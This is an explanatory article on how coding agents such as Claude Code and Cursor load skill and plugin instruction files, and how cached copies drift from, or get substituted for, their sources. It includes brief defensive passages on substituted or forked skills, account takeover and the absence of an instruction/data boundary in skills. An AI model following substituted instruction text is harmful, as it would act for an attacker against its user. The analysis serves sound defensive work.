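# Version drift and provenance of the instructions AI agents load at runtime

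## What instruction files are and how an agent loads them

Coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, are programs that let a language model read files, run commands and change code at a user's request. The model starts each session knowing nothing about the project or how its owners like things done. People provide this information in instruction files, which are text files that the agent reads and treats as directions. The agent usually reads a copy. That copy may be older than its source, or someone may have edited or replaced it, and the agent usually has no way to tell.

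The simplest instruction file belongs to a project and sits in its folder under a name such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md. The agent loads it at the start of every session. A typical line is "this repo uses pnpm, not npm" (two competing tools for installing JavaScript packages). This example comes from Grida's *Skills and Project Instructions*, a design document for one agent product.

A skill holds knowledge that the agent needs only for some tasks. It is a folder with an instruction file called SKILL.md and, optionally, scripts and reference documents. *Skills are infrastructure, and a new open-source artifact class*, an article from George Washington University's OSPO, describes a skill by Duncan Brown, vice president for research at Syracuse University. The skill contains rules such as Syracuse's fringe-benefit rates and the US National Institutes of Health salary cap, and an agent can use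 it to turn a plain description of a research proposal into a budget spreadsheet.

*SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes skills from tools, which perform one fixed operation, and from plans, which an agent makes for one task and then discards. It cites the SkillsBench benchmark, in which curated skills raised agents' success rate by 16.2 percentage points on average, while skills the agents wrote themselves lowered it by 1.3 points.

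Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025, released it as an open standard that December and later transferred it to a foundation under the Linux Foundation, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Several dozen agent products have adopted it, and community marketplaces list hundreds of thousands of skills.

### What a skill and a plugin contain

Here is an invented SKILL.md of the kind a software team might keep for its releases:

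```
---
name: publish-package
description: Publishes this team's packages. Use when the user asks for a release.
metadata:
  version: "1.1"
---
1. Run the test suite.
2. Run scripts/scan.sh and stop if it finds a password or key.
3. Publish the package.
```

The part between the dashed lines is the frontmatter, a short block of labelled fields. Everything below it is the body, which is prose with no required format. The script in step 2 is a separate file in the same folder.

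A plugin bundles skills and other components so that they can be installed in one step. Anthropic's plugins can also include definitions of helper agents, connections to servers that give the model more tools, and hooks, which are commands that Claude Code runs automatically at set moments, such as after every edit. An optional manifest file, plugin.json, describes the bundle, and its only required key is a name.

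Users mostly get plugins from a marketplace, which Anthropic describes as "a catalog, not a hosted store". A marketplace is a repository or folder containing a file, marketplace.json, that lists plugins and where to fetch each one. A plugin's files can be in the same repository, another repository, an npm package or a zip file on a web server. Different people may therefore maintain the marketplace and the plugin, and each can change their part without involving the other.

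### From the author's repository to the model

Suppose the team puts publish-package into a plugin called release-tools and pushes it to a git host. A marketplace maintainer then adds an entry for the plugin. According to Anthropic, the entry needs a name and a source. A user registers the marketplace with one command and then installs `release-tools@team-market`. Claude Code looks up the source, fetches the files and copies the plugin's directory to a cache on the user's machine.

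From then on, the loader reads the cached copy. (The loader is the part of the agent program that finds instruction files and gives their text to the model.) The author's next commit doesn't change that copy, and the product's version rules determine when an update arrives. If developers register a marketplace from a folder on their own machine, Claude Code reads a plugin inside that folder in place instead of using a cached copy.

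At the start of a session, the loader scans its folders for skills. Agent Skills' *How to add skills support to your agent*, the standard's guide for people who write loaders, sets a minimum of three items to record for each skill: the name, the description and the path of the SKILL.md on disk. Sample code from AI SDK, a toolkit for building AI applications, records only those three. At this point the model receives only the names and descriptions, which take up 50 to 100 tokens (word fragments) per skill.

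The guide describes it as a universal convention that a project's skill overrides a user's personal skill of the same name. In Claude Code, the personal skill overrides the project's, according to Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills*. Two agents on one machine can therefore load different skills under the same name.

When the user asks for a release, the model matches the request against the skill descriptions, picks publish-package, and loads its whole body into the conversation. It loads reference documents only if the body points to them and the task needs them. In Claude Code, the body arrives as a single message and stays in the conversation for later turns. Claude Code does not re-read the file on those turns, so if someone edits it mid-session, the conversation still contains the old text. When Claude Code summarises a conversation that has grown too long, it keeps only the first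 5,000 tokens of each skill and may drop older skills entirely.

The agent then runs the tests and the scan and publishes the package, typically with access to the user's own files and credentials. Anthropic writes, "What the plugin runs, it runs as you". The extent of this access depends on the setting. Li and colleagues point out that the same SKILL.md runs in a sandbox on Anthropic's API and with full local rights in Claude Code, which now also offers isolation modes. They add that the source code of a bundled script never enters the conversation. The model receives the script's output and continues from there.

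### Why prose works like code

An agent acts on the instruction files it loads, so editing one sentence can change what it does. If someone deletes step 2 from publish-package, the next release goes out without a scan, even though no program code has changed. In an ordinary software project, a text file about releases is documentation, and it has no effect until a person reads it and decides what to do.

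Li and colleagues compare this with databases. A well-written program sends a database its query and the user's data separately, so the database doesn't run the data as a command. But the directions a skill's author wrote and any text the skill pulls in at runtime both reach the model as natural language, so the agent program has no basis for treating only some of it as commands.

The text also arrives without a reliable mark of origin. The Agent Skills guide describes two ways to deliver a skill's body to the model. In the first, the model opens SKILL.md with its ordinary file-reading tool and gets the whole file, including the line `version: "1.1"`. The file's author wrote that line, and an impostor can copy it. In the second, a dedicated tool returns the skill, and most existing tools of this kind strip the frontmatter first, which removes the version line. The guide suggests wrapping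 the body in tags that give the skill's name and folder, but these only identify where the file is on this disk, not where it came from.

The guide also suggests that loaders skip a project's skills until the user has marked the project folder as trusted. This is a useful safeguard against a freshly downloaded repository, but the mark applies to the folder and doesn't identify which version of a skill the folder will contain a month later.

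### Commits, digests and pins

Most published skills are stored in git, the standard system for tracking changes to source code. A commit is a saved state of all the files in a repository, and git gives each commit an identifier computed from its content and history. A branch name such as `main` is a label that moves to the newest commit each time the author adds one.

A digest does a similar job for a single file. It is a short fingerprint that a program computes from the file's bytes. Capitalizing one letter changes the whole value. Under SHA-256, a common method, the digest of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, and the digest of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3.

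A pin is a recorded commit identifier or digest that fixes which content may go onto a machine. In a Claude Code marketplace entry, a git source can name a branch or tag in the `ref` field, or pin one exact commit in the `sha` field. Suppose version 1.0 of publish-package is commit a1f3 and version 1.1, which added the password scan, is commit c94e (real identifiers are much longer). An entry that names the `main` branch delivers version 1.1 to anyone who installs today, and later users get whatever the team has committed by then. An entry pinned to a1f3 should deliver version 1.0 until the entry is changed, which keeps out malicious changes but also the password scan.

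### Provenance, integrity and freshness

A loader could usefully check a file's provenance, integrity and freshness, since a file can pass any two of these checks and fail the third. Provenance is who made the file and how it arrived. Integrity means that the file is exactly the one its publisher released or a reviewer approved. Freshness means that it is the newest version the publisher wants in use.

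Suppose a laptop has version 1.0 of publish-package. The file came from the team, and its bytes match the digest the team recorded for 1.0. Its only problem is that it is out of date. The team has since released 1.1, which added the scan, so the agent on this laptop publishes without it.

On a second laptop, the user installed 1.1, which is still the latest release, directly from the team. Then a colleague who was tired of false alarms deleted step 2 from the local copy. The origin and version are right, but the file no longer matches the one the team published.

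Suppose a stranger copies version 1.1 word for word into an account with a similar name, and a user installs it from there. The digest matches the team's and no newer version exists, so the agent works as it should today. But provenance has failed, and this matters because the stranger decides what the next update contains.

Integrity, provenance and freshness require different evidence. Comparing a file with a recorded digest establishes its integrity, provided the record itself is sound. Establishing provenance requires something that ties the file to its maker, such as a cryptographic signature or a download from an address that only the maker controls. Freshness is harder to check because a file cannot contain the fact that a later version exists, so the check needs recent information from outside the file.

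### Stale copies, forks and substitutions

A stale copy is a genuine earlier version that an agent still follows after the publisher has replaced it. This can happen without any wrongdoing, simply because no one refreshed a cache. In a rollback, someone serves the old version as though it were the current one.

A fork is a copy that someone edits separately from its source. It can be intact and match its maintainer's latest version but still lack a scan that the original team added. Whether a fork is up to date depends on whose versions the user meant to follow. Stale copies and forks both lead to version drift, a growing difference between the text an agent follows and the text its author or owner intends.

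Substitution means replacing the expected content with other content under the same name, version or address. A loader that identifies a skill only by its name will accept the new text. If an attacker has taken over the maintainer's account, the new text also arrives through the expected channel, and only a comparison with an earlier digest or commit will reveal the change.

Users can easily confuse a stale copy with a file that is current but wrong. If the project that used pnpm moves to npm and nobody edits AGENTS.md, the agent reads the newest version of the file, unaltered and from its rightful author, and still installs packages with the wrong tool. Comparing versions or digests won't find this error, because the source is as wrong as the copy. Someone has to compare the text with the project itself. Claude Code has a command that records how to build and start an application as a skill,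 and Anthropic tells users to run it again if the build process changes. Another command, `/doctor prompt-audit`, has the model check instruction files for outdated or conflicting directions. The Syracuse budget skill also needs checking whenever a sponsor revises a rate.

### What the skill format requires

The current Agent Skills *Specification* requires two fields in a SKILL.md file, `name` and `description`. It allows four more: `license`, `compatibility`, `metadata` and `allowed-tools`. It has no field for a version, digest, signature or source. A version number appears only as a sample entry under `metadata`, where authors can record whatever they like, and Claude Code does not act on `metadata`. The specification's recommended validator checks that the frontmatter is well formed and follows the naming rules.

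Li and colleagues separate what the skill format fixes for every agent from what it leaves to each runtime, the program that loads and runs the skill. Under the format, skills are written in natural language, have no boundary between instructions and data, and include no binding statement of what they need to access. The runtime determines where code runs, how well it is isolated and how much of the system it can reach. In their analysis, the user's approval attaches to a skill's identity and not to one version of its content, and the runtime reads the files without comparing them with what the user approved. They list `context: fork` among the specification's optional fields, but the current specification does not include it; it is a Claude Code extension. They also write that the specification places an active skill at "operator level", a term the current specification does not use.

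Runtimes can differ in how they handle the `allowed-tools` field, which the specification marks as experimental. Li and colleagues report that Claude Code applies it, while the Agent SDK, Anthropic's kit for building other agents, ignores it. The field's name is misleading because in Claude Code the listed tools run without a permission prompt, but every other tool remains callable.

*Agent Skills discovery*, from specification.website, describes a draft convention, led by the network company Cloudflare, in which a website publishes an index of its skills. Each entry gives a skill's download address and SHA-256 digest. A loader can use the digest to check the integrity of a skill it has just downloaded. To repeat the check later, it would have to store the digest separately, because the SKILL.md format has no field for one.

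## How cached copies fall behind their source

Claude Code replaces an installed plugin only when the plugin's version label changes. It compares the label on the user's machine with the label at the source but doesn't compare the files. Even if an author rewrites an entire skill, people who already have the plugin keep the old text until the label changes.

### The cache folder and the update check

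Claude Code makes its cached copies "for security and verification purposes", according to Anthropic's *Plugins reference*, and sorts them into folders by marketplace, plugin and version. The release plugin from the earlier example would end up here:

```
~/.claude/plugins/cache/team-market/release-tools/1.0.0/
```

Each installed version has its own folder, so the files can't change while a user is in the middle of a job. The drawback is that Claude Code has to fetch every improvement, and a fetch can fail or never start.

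An automatic update runs as follows:

1. Claude Code refreshes its local copy of the marketplace's catalogue.
2. It works out the plugin's current version label.
3. It compares that label with the installed one and stops if they match.
4. If they differ, it copies the new files into a new folder and marks the old folder for deletion.
5. The next session reads the new folder.

The old folder stays on disk for about 14 days so that sessions already using it don't break. Claude Code's search tools skip it during that time, which keeps the agent from finding outdated plugin files while searching for something else.

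### Where the version label comes from

For most plugins, Claude Code takes the label from the first item on this list that exists:

1. the `version` field in the plugin's own manifest, plugin.json
2. the `version` field in the plugin's entry in the marketplace catalogue
3. the commit identifier of the source, if the plugin comes from a git repository
4. the first 12 characters of the SHA-256 digest, if the plugin comes as a zip archive
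5. the word `unknown`, for npm packages and for local folders outside git

A `version` field changes only when a person edits it, but it takes priority over commit identifiers and digests, which change with the content. Anthropic tells authors that if they set a version and push new commits without raising it, existing users don't receive them, and `/plugin update` reports "already at the latest version".

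An author who sets version numbers can commit unfinished work without sending it to users, who get only the releases the author intended. But this depends on someone remembering to edit one line, and no error message appears if they forget.

Recording a new digest for a plugin archive doesn't update existing copies unless the version also changes. The catalogue entry for a zip archive can include the archive's digest, and Claude Code refuses a download that doesn't match it. Suppose the author uploads a corrected archive and records the new digest but leaves the version at 2.1.0. New users get the corrected archive. Anthropic's *Create and distribute a plugin marketplace* warns that existing users keep the old copy, because the version string triggers updates.

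An npm plugin with no version field in either file would presumably also never update, because the same comparison matches `unknown` with `unknown`.

The rule doesn't apply to plugins that a program on the user's machine generates. Claude Code always includes a hash in the label of such a plugin, and by default it computes that hash from the plugin's contents. A later edition of Anthropic's *Plugins reference* also exempts plugins from marketplaces hosted on claude.ai and plugins that Claude Code reads in place from a local marketplace folder.

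Cached copies of local plugins used to fall behind as well. Kusnierczyk's *Claude Code Plugin Cache* describes editing a plugin file on disk, restarting Claude Code and getting the old copy again because the version number in plugin.json hadn't changed. The fix was to change the number or delete the cache folder after every edit. According to Anthropic's current documentation, such edits take effect at the start of the next session, so this problem seems to be gone.

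### Three commits with the same label

Suppose the team behind release-tools makes three commits in March and never edits the version in plugin.json. (The identifiers and digests here are invented and shortened.)

| Date | Commit | Change to the publish-package skill | `version` in plugin.json | Digest of SKILL.md |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March | a1f3 | First release: run the tests, then publish | 1.0.0 | 5e1b |
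| 9 March | c94e | Adds the scan for passwords and keys | 1.0.0 | 90d2 |
| 20 March | e07b | Adds a step to ask the user before publishing | 1.0.0 | c3a8 |

Ana installs the plugin on 3 March and Ben installs it on 21 March. Both machines now have a cache folder named `1.0.0`, and `claude plugin list` prints version 1.0.0 on each. But Ana's SKILL.md has the digest 5e1b and Ben's has c3a8. Ana's agent publishes packages without scanning them or asking anyone, while Ben's scans them and asks before publishing.

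Ana hears about the scan from a colleague and runs an update. Claude Code looks up the label at the source, finds 1.0.0, and reports that she already has the latest version. Her version number also matches Ben's, so they would have to compare the text or the digests to find the difference.

The team may have raised the version line in SKILL.md to 1.1 when it added the scan, but that would change nothing for Ana, because Claude Code ignores that line.

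Cached copies can easily fall behind in a team that shares a repository. A developer can commit a setting that turns a plugin on for everyone, but the setting doesn't download the plugin. Anthropic has each collaborator run the install command once per clone. People join projects at different times, so they install the plugin at different times, and the setting doesn't record which commit of the plugin they should have.

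If the team had left `version` out of both plugin.json and the catalogue, Claude Code would have labelled Ana's copy with its commit, a1f3. At her next update, that label would differ from the source's label, e07b, so she would get the scan and the confirmation step together. Until then, she and Ben would at least see different labels.

Anthropic recommends leaving out the version number for internal plugins and plugins under active development, and setting one explicitly for published plugins with a stable release cycle. Without an explicit number, users receive every commit, including careless ones, and can't tell from a version label such as `e07b` which of two copies is newer. A skill's command can also change with every update. This happens when a plugin consists of a single SKILL.md at its root and the file has no `name` field, because Claude Code then names the skill after its folder,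 and the folder's name is the version label.

### A newer number in the catalogue

Say the maintainer of team-market, who isn't part of the plugin's team, notices the new scan and sets release-tools to version 1.1.0 in the catalogue. The manifest in the plugin's repository still has 1.0.0. Claude Code uses the manifest's number without warning, so Ana stays on 1.0.0 and the maintainer believes the update went out.

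Anthropic has the version in a plugin's manifest override the one in the catalogue. Maintainers could easily expect the opposite, because the catalogue overrides the manifest for the display name and for whether a plugin starts switched on.

Anthropic's `claude plugin validate` command warns about mismatched version numbers when a maintainer runs it on a marketplace, but only for plugins whose files are in the marketplace's own folder. If release-tools has its own repository, the maintainer has to notice the mismatch without the command's help. Anthropic advises against setting the version in both places.

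The same comparison can break release channels. A company might run one marketplace that points to a plugin's `stable` branch and another that points to its `latest` branch. If plugin.json has the same version number on both branches, Claude Code treats the two versions as identical and skips the update.

### Catalogues that don't refresh

A cached plugin can fall behind when Claude Code hasn't checked its source recently. Most marketplaces from outside Anthropic update automatically only if the user turns that on, and no single command updates every plugin. Running `claude plugin marketplace update` in a shell without naming a marketplace refreshes every catalogue but leaves the installed plugins at their old versions. The "Update marketplace" item in the `/plugin` menu refreshes one catalogue and updates most of the plugins installed from it.

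Anthropic says updates from private marketplaces "may fail intermittently". When Claude Code refreshes a catalogue in the background, it turns off the helper programs that supply git passwords, so it can't log in to a private repository over HTTPS. It then tries to download the whole repository again with the stored credentials, but by default it stops any git operation after 120 seconds. Users can set a variable that keeps the existing copy when a refresh fails, so their plugins continue to work from the last successful refresh, even if that copy is old.

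*Claude code plugin bug 100*, the software company MadAppGang's notes on Claude Code 2.1.92, describes a worse outcome for the company's own marketplace, which has 16 plugins and about 4,000 files. If the second download also failed, the local catalogue folder stayed missing, with a warning in the log but nothing on the screen. According to Anthropic's current guide, Claude Code tries to restore the previous copy after such a failure, but the restoration is "best-effort".

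### Sessions that are already running

A successful plugin update changes the files on disk, but the user's current session keeps the versions it loaded. Claude Code shows a notice that the plugin has a new version and that the user can run `/reload-plugins` to apply it.

Reloading a plugin doesn't always update every part of it. Anthropic lists hooks and connections to tool servers among the parts that switch to the new folder. Monitors, which are background commands that watch for events such as new log entries, stay on the old version until the session restarts. In a session without an interactive terminal, the plugin's tool servers also stay on the old version until the next session. One session can therefore combine new instructions with old helper programs.

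Users also have a small financial reason to put off the reload. The model's provider stores its work on a conversation so later requests cost less. If a reload would invalidate that stored work, Claude Code warns the user and leaves the new version pending. The user can force the reload and pay full price for one request. If someone keeps a session open for days, the old version may stay in use the whole time.

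### Container images

Companies often run agents in containers, which start from a prepared file system image. To avoid downloading plugins at every start, an administrator can install them in a folder while building the image and point Claude Code at that folder, which Anthropic calls a seed directory.

Claude Code never writes to a seed directory, and it turns off automatic updates for the marketplaces in it. A user who tries to update one by hand gets an error with advice to ask the administrator for a new image. Registering the same marketplace in the settings doesn't help, because Claude Code still uses the seed's copy and overwrites the user's entry each time it starts. An image from January therefore gives every container the January instructions until someone builds a new one.

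An administrator can also list several seed directories. Claude Code searches them in order and uses the first one that contains the plugin, so it can load an old copy even when a later directory has a newer one.

This is a reasonable tradeoff for automated jobs, where a company wants every run to behave the same way. The risk is that a team can forget the image contains instructions as well as programs. It might promptly rebuild an image for an operating system security fix but not think to rebuild it when a paragraph in a SKILL.md changes.

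Hosted environments can also hold outdated copies. In *Cloud env is not loading team plugins*, a user of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, compared two cloud sessions on version 3.6.31, a build from the end of May 2026. The first session after a change to the plugin's repository had a copy of the plugin that may have been several days old. The user would have accepted an old copy, but the agent loaded none of the plugin's rules or skills in that session.

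### Loose skill folders

Many people copy a skill's folder into the directory where their agent looks for skills instead of installing a plugin. The skill works immediately, but nothing in the folder records where it came from, so the agent program has no source to check for updates.

Omni, a data analytics company that publishes skills for its product, gives Claude Code users a setting for automatic updates. It tells users of Cursor and several other agents to rerun the installation command or copy the folders again, so those users have to find out for themselves when the skills have changed.

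RHPDS's *Updating Cursor Skills*, a guide for people who build product demonstrations at Red Hat, includes a script that users run to update their installed skills. The script reads the version from the installed files, fetches the latest one from GitHub, shows the changes, makes a backup and installs the new skills. The guide recommends checking for updates monthly and installing critical fixes as soon as the team announces them, for instance on Slack. A user who follows that schedule but misses an announcement can work from old instructions for about a month.

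Cursor's community site, cursor.directory, has buttons that add a rule or a skill to the user's setup. According to a reply in *Plugin updates, local overrides, and cursor.directory trust boundary* on Cursor's forum, each click adds the rule or skill once and does not sync it later. The reply also says that users who edit an installed marketplace plugin lose their changes at the next update, because Cursor replaces the whole folder. To keep a change, they have to move to a separate copy, which then stops receiving updates.

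### A Claude Code report of the wrong copy loading

Even when the right version is on disk, the loader may read a different one. MadAppGang's *The [0] That Broke Plugin Isolation* describes a case of this in Claude Code 2.1. The article is undated, but the company's notes on version 2.1.92 are from April 2026.

One of the company's projects had version 4.0.2 of a terminal plugin, and the project's settings, the `/plugins` command and a separate management tool all showed that version. Yet a new session started with six tools from a server that version 4.0.0 had removed. Old command names also appeared instead of the new ones.

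The machine had 21 projects with this plugin, 18 on versions between 1.0.0 and 2.1.0 and three on 4.0.2. Claude Code keeps one list of all installations, with the project and cache folder for each. According to MadAppGang, the screens that display versions looked up the current project's entry, while the loader took the first entry in the list. That entry belonged to a different project, which had installed version 2.0.0.

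MadAppGang concludes that all 21 projects were loading version 2.0.0, but it inferred that count from the loader's code. Its article documents the symptoms closely for only one project and mentions similar ones with a second plugin. Those symptoms are hard to explain without an old version being loaded, because tools from a removed server can't appear unless something starts that server. MadAppGang proposed a one-line fix, but it isn't clear whether Anthropic has adopted it.

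This kind of fault would be worse for Ana than the three identical labels. Even if she did everything right, saw the new version number and found the new SKILL.md in her cache, her agent could still follow the old file.

### Cursor's team marketplaces

Cursor names each cache folder after a commit, so two commits can't share a folder even if their manifests have identical labels. Cursor's users have still had old copies, because Cursor's own record of the newest commit was out of date.

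In March 2026, a user named shashanklmurthy set up a team marketplace to find out how long a skill update takes to reach everyone in a company. The user wrote in *Team Marketplace*, a bug report for Cursor 2.6.13, that even with automatic refresh on, new and edited skills appeared only after the user deleted the cache folder, pressed the refresh button and reinstalled the plugin.

A Cursor employee later replied that the mechanism should now be fixed. In April, on version 3.0.13, a change to a skill still hadn't arrived after a couple of hours. This time, pressing the refresh button in the online dashboard was enough, so the fix had helped. Another user then reported that a plugin newly added to the repository didn't appear, and the staff acknowledged "a few open bugs".

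By late July, the situation had improved for some teams. In *Plugin Update & Version Management*, a staff member wrote that updates work correctly for team marketplaces imported from GitHub. Cursor checks these repositories at most once every ten minutes, and users get any updates when they restart the editor or return to its window. New plugins still don't appear until an administrator imports the repository again. Automatic refresh remained unreliable for repositories on Azure DevOps, Microsoft's code-hosting service. In *ADO based Teams Marketplace not auto-updating*, one user said their IT administrator had to "click refresh constantly".

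### Cursor plugins stuck on their first commit

Individuals can add a plugin to Cursor by giving its GitHub repository's address. In June 2026, on version 3.8.22, a user found that such a plugin stayed on an old commit. Reinstalling didn't help, and when the user deleted the cached files, Cursor recreated them with the old commit after a restart. The marketplace screen still showed a recent "last updated" time. Cursor's staff reproduced the stale copy, according to */add-plugin GitHub imports can get stuck on stale plugin versions*.

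In July, a user of version 3.11.13 traced the copies of one plugin, zion-nocode, and posted the results in *Plugin marketplace sync is stale*:

| Copy | Plugin version | Date of the commit |
|---|---|---|
| Author's repository on GitHub | 2.1.5 | 13 July |
| Cursor's local copy of the marketplace | 2.1.3 | 12 July |
| Copy in use | 2.0.21 | 5 July |

The copy in use was six releases behind, but only eight days, because the plugin's developer was evidently releasing almost daily. The gap would have kept growing, since the update button reinstalled the same files. Cursor's staff confirmed that this happens because Cursor fixes the plugin to the commit that was current when the user first added it, and adding it again doesn't update the commit. They had no date for a fix. As a workaround, they suggested downloading the repository into a folder for local plugins, which the user then has to keep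 current.

Cursor's official marketplace lags because the company reviews every update by hand before publishing it. The delay can be long. In *Keep marketplace Superpowers plugin closer to upstream releases*, a user pointed out that the marketplace offered version 5.0.7 of a plugin when the plugin had already reached version 6. A staff member agreed to flag it for an update and suggested adding the plugin from its repository in the meantime, but warned the user to check which version was installed.

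Cursor's users can't easily tell when a cached copy is out of date. As of July, the editor didn't show which version was installed or whether a newer one existed. A user could read the commit from the cache folder's name and compare it with the repository.

### How far copies lag, and what it costs

These reports show that the faults occurred, and Cursor's staff reproduced one of them. They don't show how common old copies are, because most come from a single user or machine, and people write to a forum when something has gone wrong. Users who haven't noticed that their copies are old won't appear in them.

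They also don't measure how often an agent fails at a task because its instructions are out of date. The SkillsBench result doesn't show this, because SkillsBench compares having a skill with having none. An old skill may be nearly as good as a new one if the author has only corrected its spelling, but it may be worse than no skill if it directs the agent to a command that no longer exists.

A team could use its own machines to measure the lag and its effect on results. To measure the lag, it would compare the digest of each cached SKILL.md with the digest in the repository and count the days since the two last matched. To measure the effect, it could use `claude plugin eval`, which runs a set of test tasks several times against a plugin and scores the results. It would run the same tasks on Ana's copy and Ben's and compare the scores to see how much the missing steps affect performance.

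## Marketplaces that are added and updated automatically

Ana typed one command to register team-market and another to install the release-tools plugin. Claude Code also registers some marketplaces and downloads some plugins without either command. These can come from Anthropic, a project's settings, the user's online account or an employer, and the user may barely notice.

### The official marketplace

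Claude Code automatically registers Anthropic's official marketplace, `claude-plugins-official`, the first time each user opens an interactive session in a terminal. This adds only the marketplace's catalogue to the machine. Its plugins appear in the `/plugin` menu, and the user chooses which to install. Anthropic compares registering a marketplace to adding an app store.

Some machines don't add the marketplace automatically. A build server that only runs scripts never has an interactive session, so its setup script has to add the marketplace before installing anything from it. A company policy can also block the marketplace at the first start. According to Anthropic, Claude Code records the blocked attempt and doesn't retry when the policy changes.

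### Marketplaces in a project's settings

Anyone who can change a repository's `.claude/settings.json` can add a marketplace for everyone who works there. For Ana's team, the file might contain this:

```
{
  "extraKnownMarketplaces": {
    "team-market": {
      "source": { "source": "github", "repo": "our-team/plugins" }
    }
  },
  "enabledPlugins": { "release-tools@team-market": true }
}
```

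When Ben clones the repository and opens it, Claude Code asks whether he trusts the folder. If he agrees, it adds team-market without a separate prompt and downloads the repository that contains the catalogue, including the files of any plugins kept there. The agent doesn't load those plugins yet. The last setting turns release-tools on, but Ben still has to install it.

Ben may have agreed to more than he expects. Claude Code stores its list of marketplaces per user, not per project, so team-market should still be available in unrelated projects. If a later commit lists a second marketplace, Claude Code will presumably also add it without asking, because Ben has already trusted the folder.

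Installing a plugin can also add a marketplace, because recent versions of Claude Code let users name a plugin and its marketplace's source in one command. Inside a session, Claude Code shows the source and asks for confirmation before adding a new marketplace. Anthropic notes that the shell version of the command has no confirmation step, so a setup script can add a marketplace without the user seeing it. Installing a plugin also installs any plugins it depends on, but Claude Code blocks a dependency from a different marketplace unless the first marketplace's catalogue allows it.

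### Plugins synced from an account

Users can turn on plugins for their account on claude.ai, Anthropic's website, and organizations can turn them on for their members. Whenever a user starts a terminal session while signed in to that account, Claude Code downloads the whole plugins in the background, without the user running an install command on that machine. They are listed under names such as `release-tools@synced`. If one changes during a session, the user sees a reload notice, as with other plugins.

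Anthropic's *Manage plugins for your organization* lists four settings that an organization's owners can choose for each plugin: not available, available to install, installed by default, and required. Plugins set to installed by default or required also install in members' Claude Code, where their hooks run on members' own computers. Members can turn off a default plugin but not a required one, so Anthropic advises owners to review a plugin's hooks before requiring it.

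On Enterprise plans, owners can choose a different setting for each group of members. When someone belongs to several groups, the most permissive setting applies, and "required" counts as the most permissive. For example, if Legal hides a plugin and Engineering requires it, a person in both groups gets the plugin and can't remove it. Anthropic says these groups aren't meant as a security boundary.

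An organization's marketplace can be a copy of a GitHub repository. Each sync replaces all the marketplace's plugins with the repository's current contents and can take up to 30 minutes. If a sync fails, members keep the last version that synced successfully.

Anthropic's guide contradicts itself about what starts an automatic sync. One passage says that pushing directly to the branch is enough, but another says that it takes a merged pull request (a reviewed set of changes) that raises a plugin's version. If the second passage is right, a fix pushed directly to the branch doesn't reach members until someone starts a sync by hand. Whichever is right, a manual sync is the safer choice for an owner who needs a fix to go out quickly.

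### Marketplaces set by an administrator

Administrators can register marketplaces and install plugins through managed settings, which users and projects can't override. These plugins appear in the user's list with the scope "Managed", and users can't disable or uninstall them from there. The copies on disk are ordinary cached copies. Administrators can also provide preinstalled plugins in container images, as described in the previous section.

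An administrator's choice can determine whether a team has the right skill. If Ana's company registers team-market and installs release-tools through managed settings, Ben doesn't have to remember the install command. The company also becomes responsible for noticing when the plugin is wrong, since Ben can't turn it off.

### Which marketplaces update automatically

As of late 2026, automatic updates are on by default for Anthropic's official marketplaces, except `knowledge-work-plugins` and `first-party-plugins`, and for marketplaces added from claude.ai. They are off by default for everything else, including Anthropic's community marketplace, third-party marketplaces and local development folders. Users can change the setting for each marketplace in the `/plugin` menu.

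These defaults make some sense. Someone who runs Claude Code already trusts Anthropic to update the program, so accepting its plugin updates adds little risk. They have less reason to trust a stranger's marketplace. But even with a trusted catalogue, automatic updates deliver whatever a plugin's author releases next, unless the catalogue pins the plugin to a commit.

Suppose the release-tools team publishes version 1.2.0 early on Monday and accidentally leaves out the password scan, which 1.1.0 had. The team notices and publishes 1.2.1 that evening. Ana has automatic updates on, while Ben and Chloe have them off. Chloe installs the plugin for the first time on Monday. Each of them starts one session a day and never reloads plugins during it.

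| Day | Ana's agent follows | Ben's agent follows | Chloe's agent follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1.1.0 | 1.1.0 | 1.2.0, no scan |
| Tuesday | 1.2.0, no scan | 1.1.0 | 1.2.0, no scan |
| Wednesday | 1.2.1 | 1.1.0 | 1.2.0, no scan |

Ana starts using the bad release on Tuesday, after the team has already fixed it, because each session loads its plugins before Claude Code checks for updates. Her Monday session downloads the bad release, 1.2.0. Her Tuesday session loads 1.2.0 and then downloads the fix, 1.2.1, which her Wednesday session loads. If she had reloaded her plugins whenever the update notice appeared, she would have received both the bad release and the fix about a day earlier.

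Ben avoids the mistake because he doesn't update. If Monday's release had added the scan instead of dropping it, he would have missed the scan for the same reason. Chloe is worst off because she installed the plugin on the one day it was broken and keeps that version until she updates it herself.

Automatic updates therefore spread a bad release to almost everyone, but they limit how long it stays installed. With manual updates, fewer people get the bad release, but those who do can keep it for months. A team that chooses manual updates needs some other way to tell people like Chloe about a fix.

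In Claude Code, some plugins can update even when automatic updates are off. A marketplace entry can have a local program generate the plugin's files, for instance to match the version of a development tool on that machine. Claude Code reruns the program once per session and installs the result if it has changed. It runs only the exact command that the user accepted. If the marketplace changes the command, the user keeps the existing copy of the plugin until they review the new command.

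### When the catalogue is newer than the plugin

Refreshing every catalogue from the shell does not update the installed plugins. Ana could see release-tools 1.2.1 in the refreshed catalogue and assume she has it, while her agent still follows 1.1.0.

Apache Magpie, a collection of 70 skills for running open-source projects, gives its Claude Code users two update commands. The first refreshes the catalogue and the second updates the plugin. Magpie also includes a hook that compares the installed version with the last one it recorded and notifies the user if they differ. The hook makes no network calls, so it can't alert a user who skipped the second command that a newer version exists.

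Keeping the catalogue separate from the plugins lets a user see what's available before accepting it. However, the catalogue's date doesn't reliably show how old an agent's instructions are, so the user has to compare the installed plugin with the one the catalogue points to.

If a plugin's marketplace entry includes a command that fetches a password for the download, Claude Code won't run that command during a bulk or background update. The plugin stays on its old version until the user updates it individually and approves the command.

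### One marketplace per name

Users and settings files refer to a plugin by its name and its marketplace's name, as in `release-tools@team-market`. The identifier doesn't include the marketplace's address. According to Anthropic's marketplace guide, each user can register only one marketplace per name, and adding a second with the same name replaces the first.

This could happen by accident. Two teams in a large company might both call their marketplace team-market and both have a plugin called release-tools. If someone added the first team's marketplace and later the second's, the same identifier would then point to different files.

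Anthropic may have tightened this rule since it wrote the guide, as newer versions of Claude Code seem to block at least some replacements. Anthropic's *Claude Code Documentation Map*, last updated on 16 November 2026, lists the error "Marketplace is already added from a different source" and another for a marketplace whose source doesn't match the entry for that name in the user's or administrator's settings.

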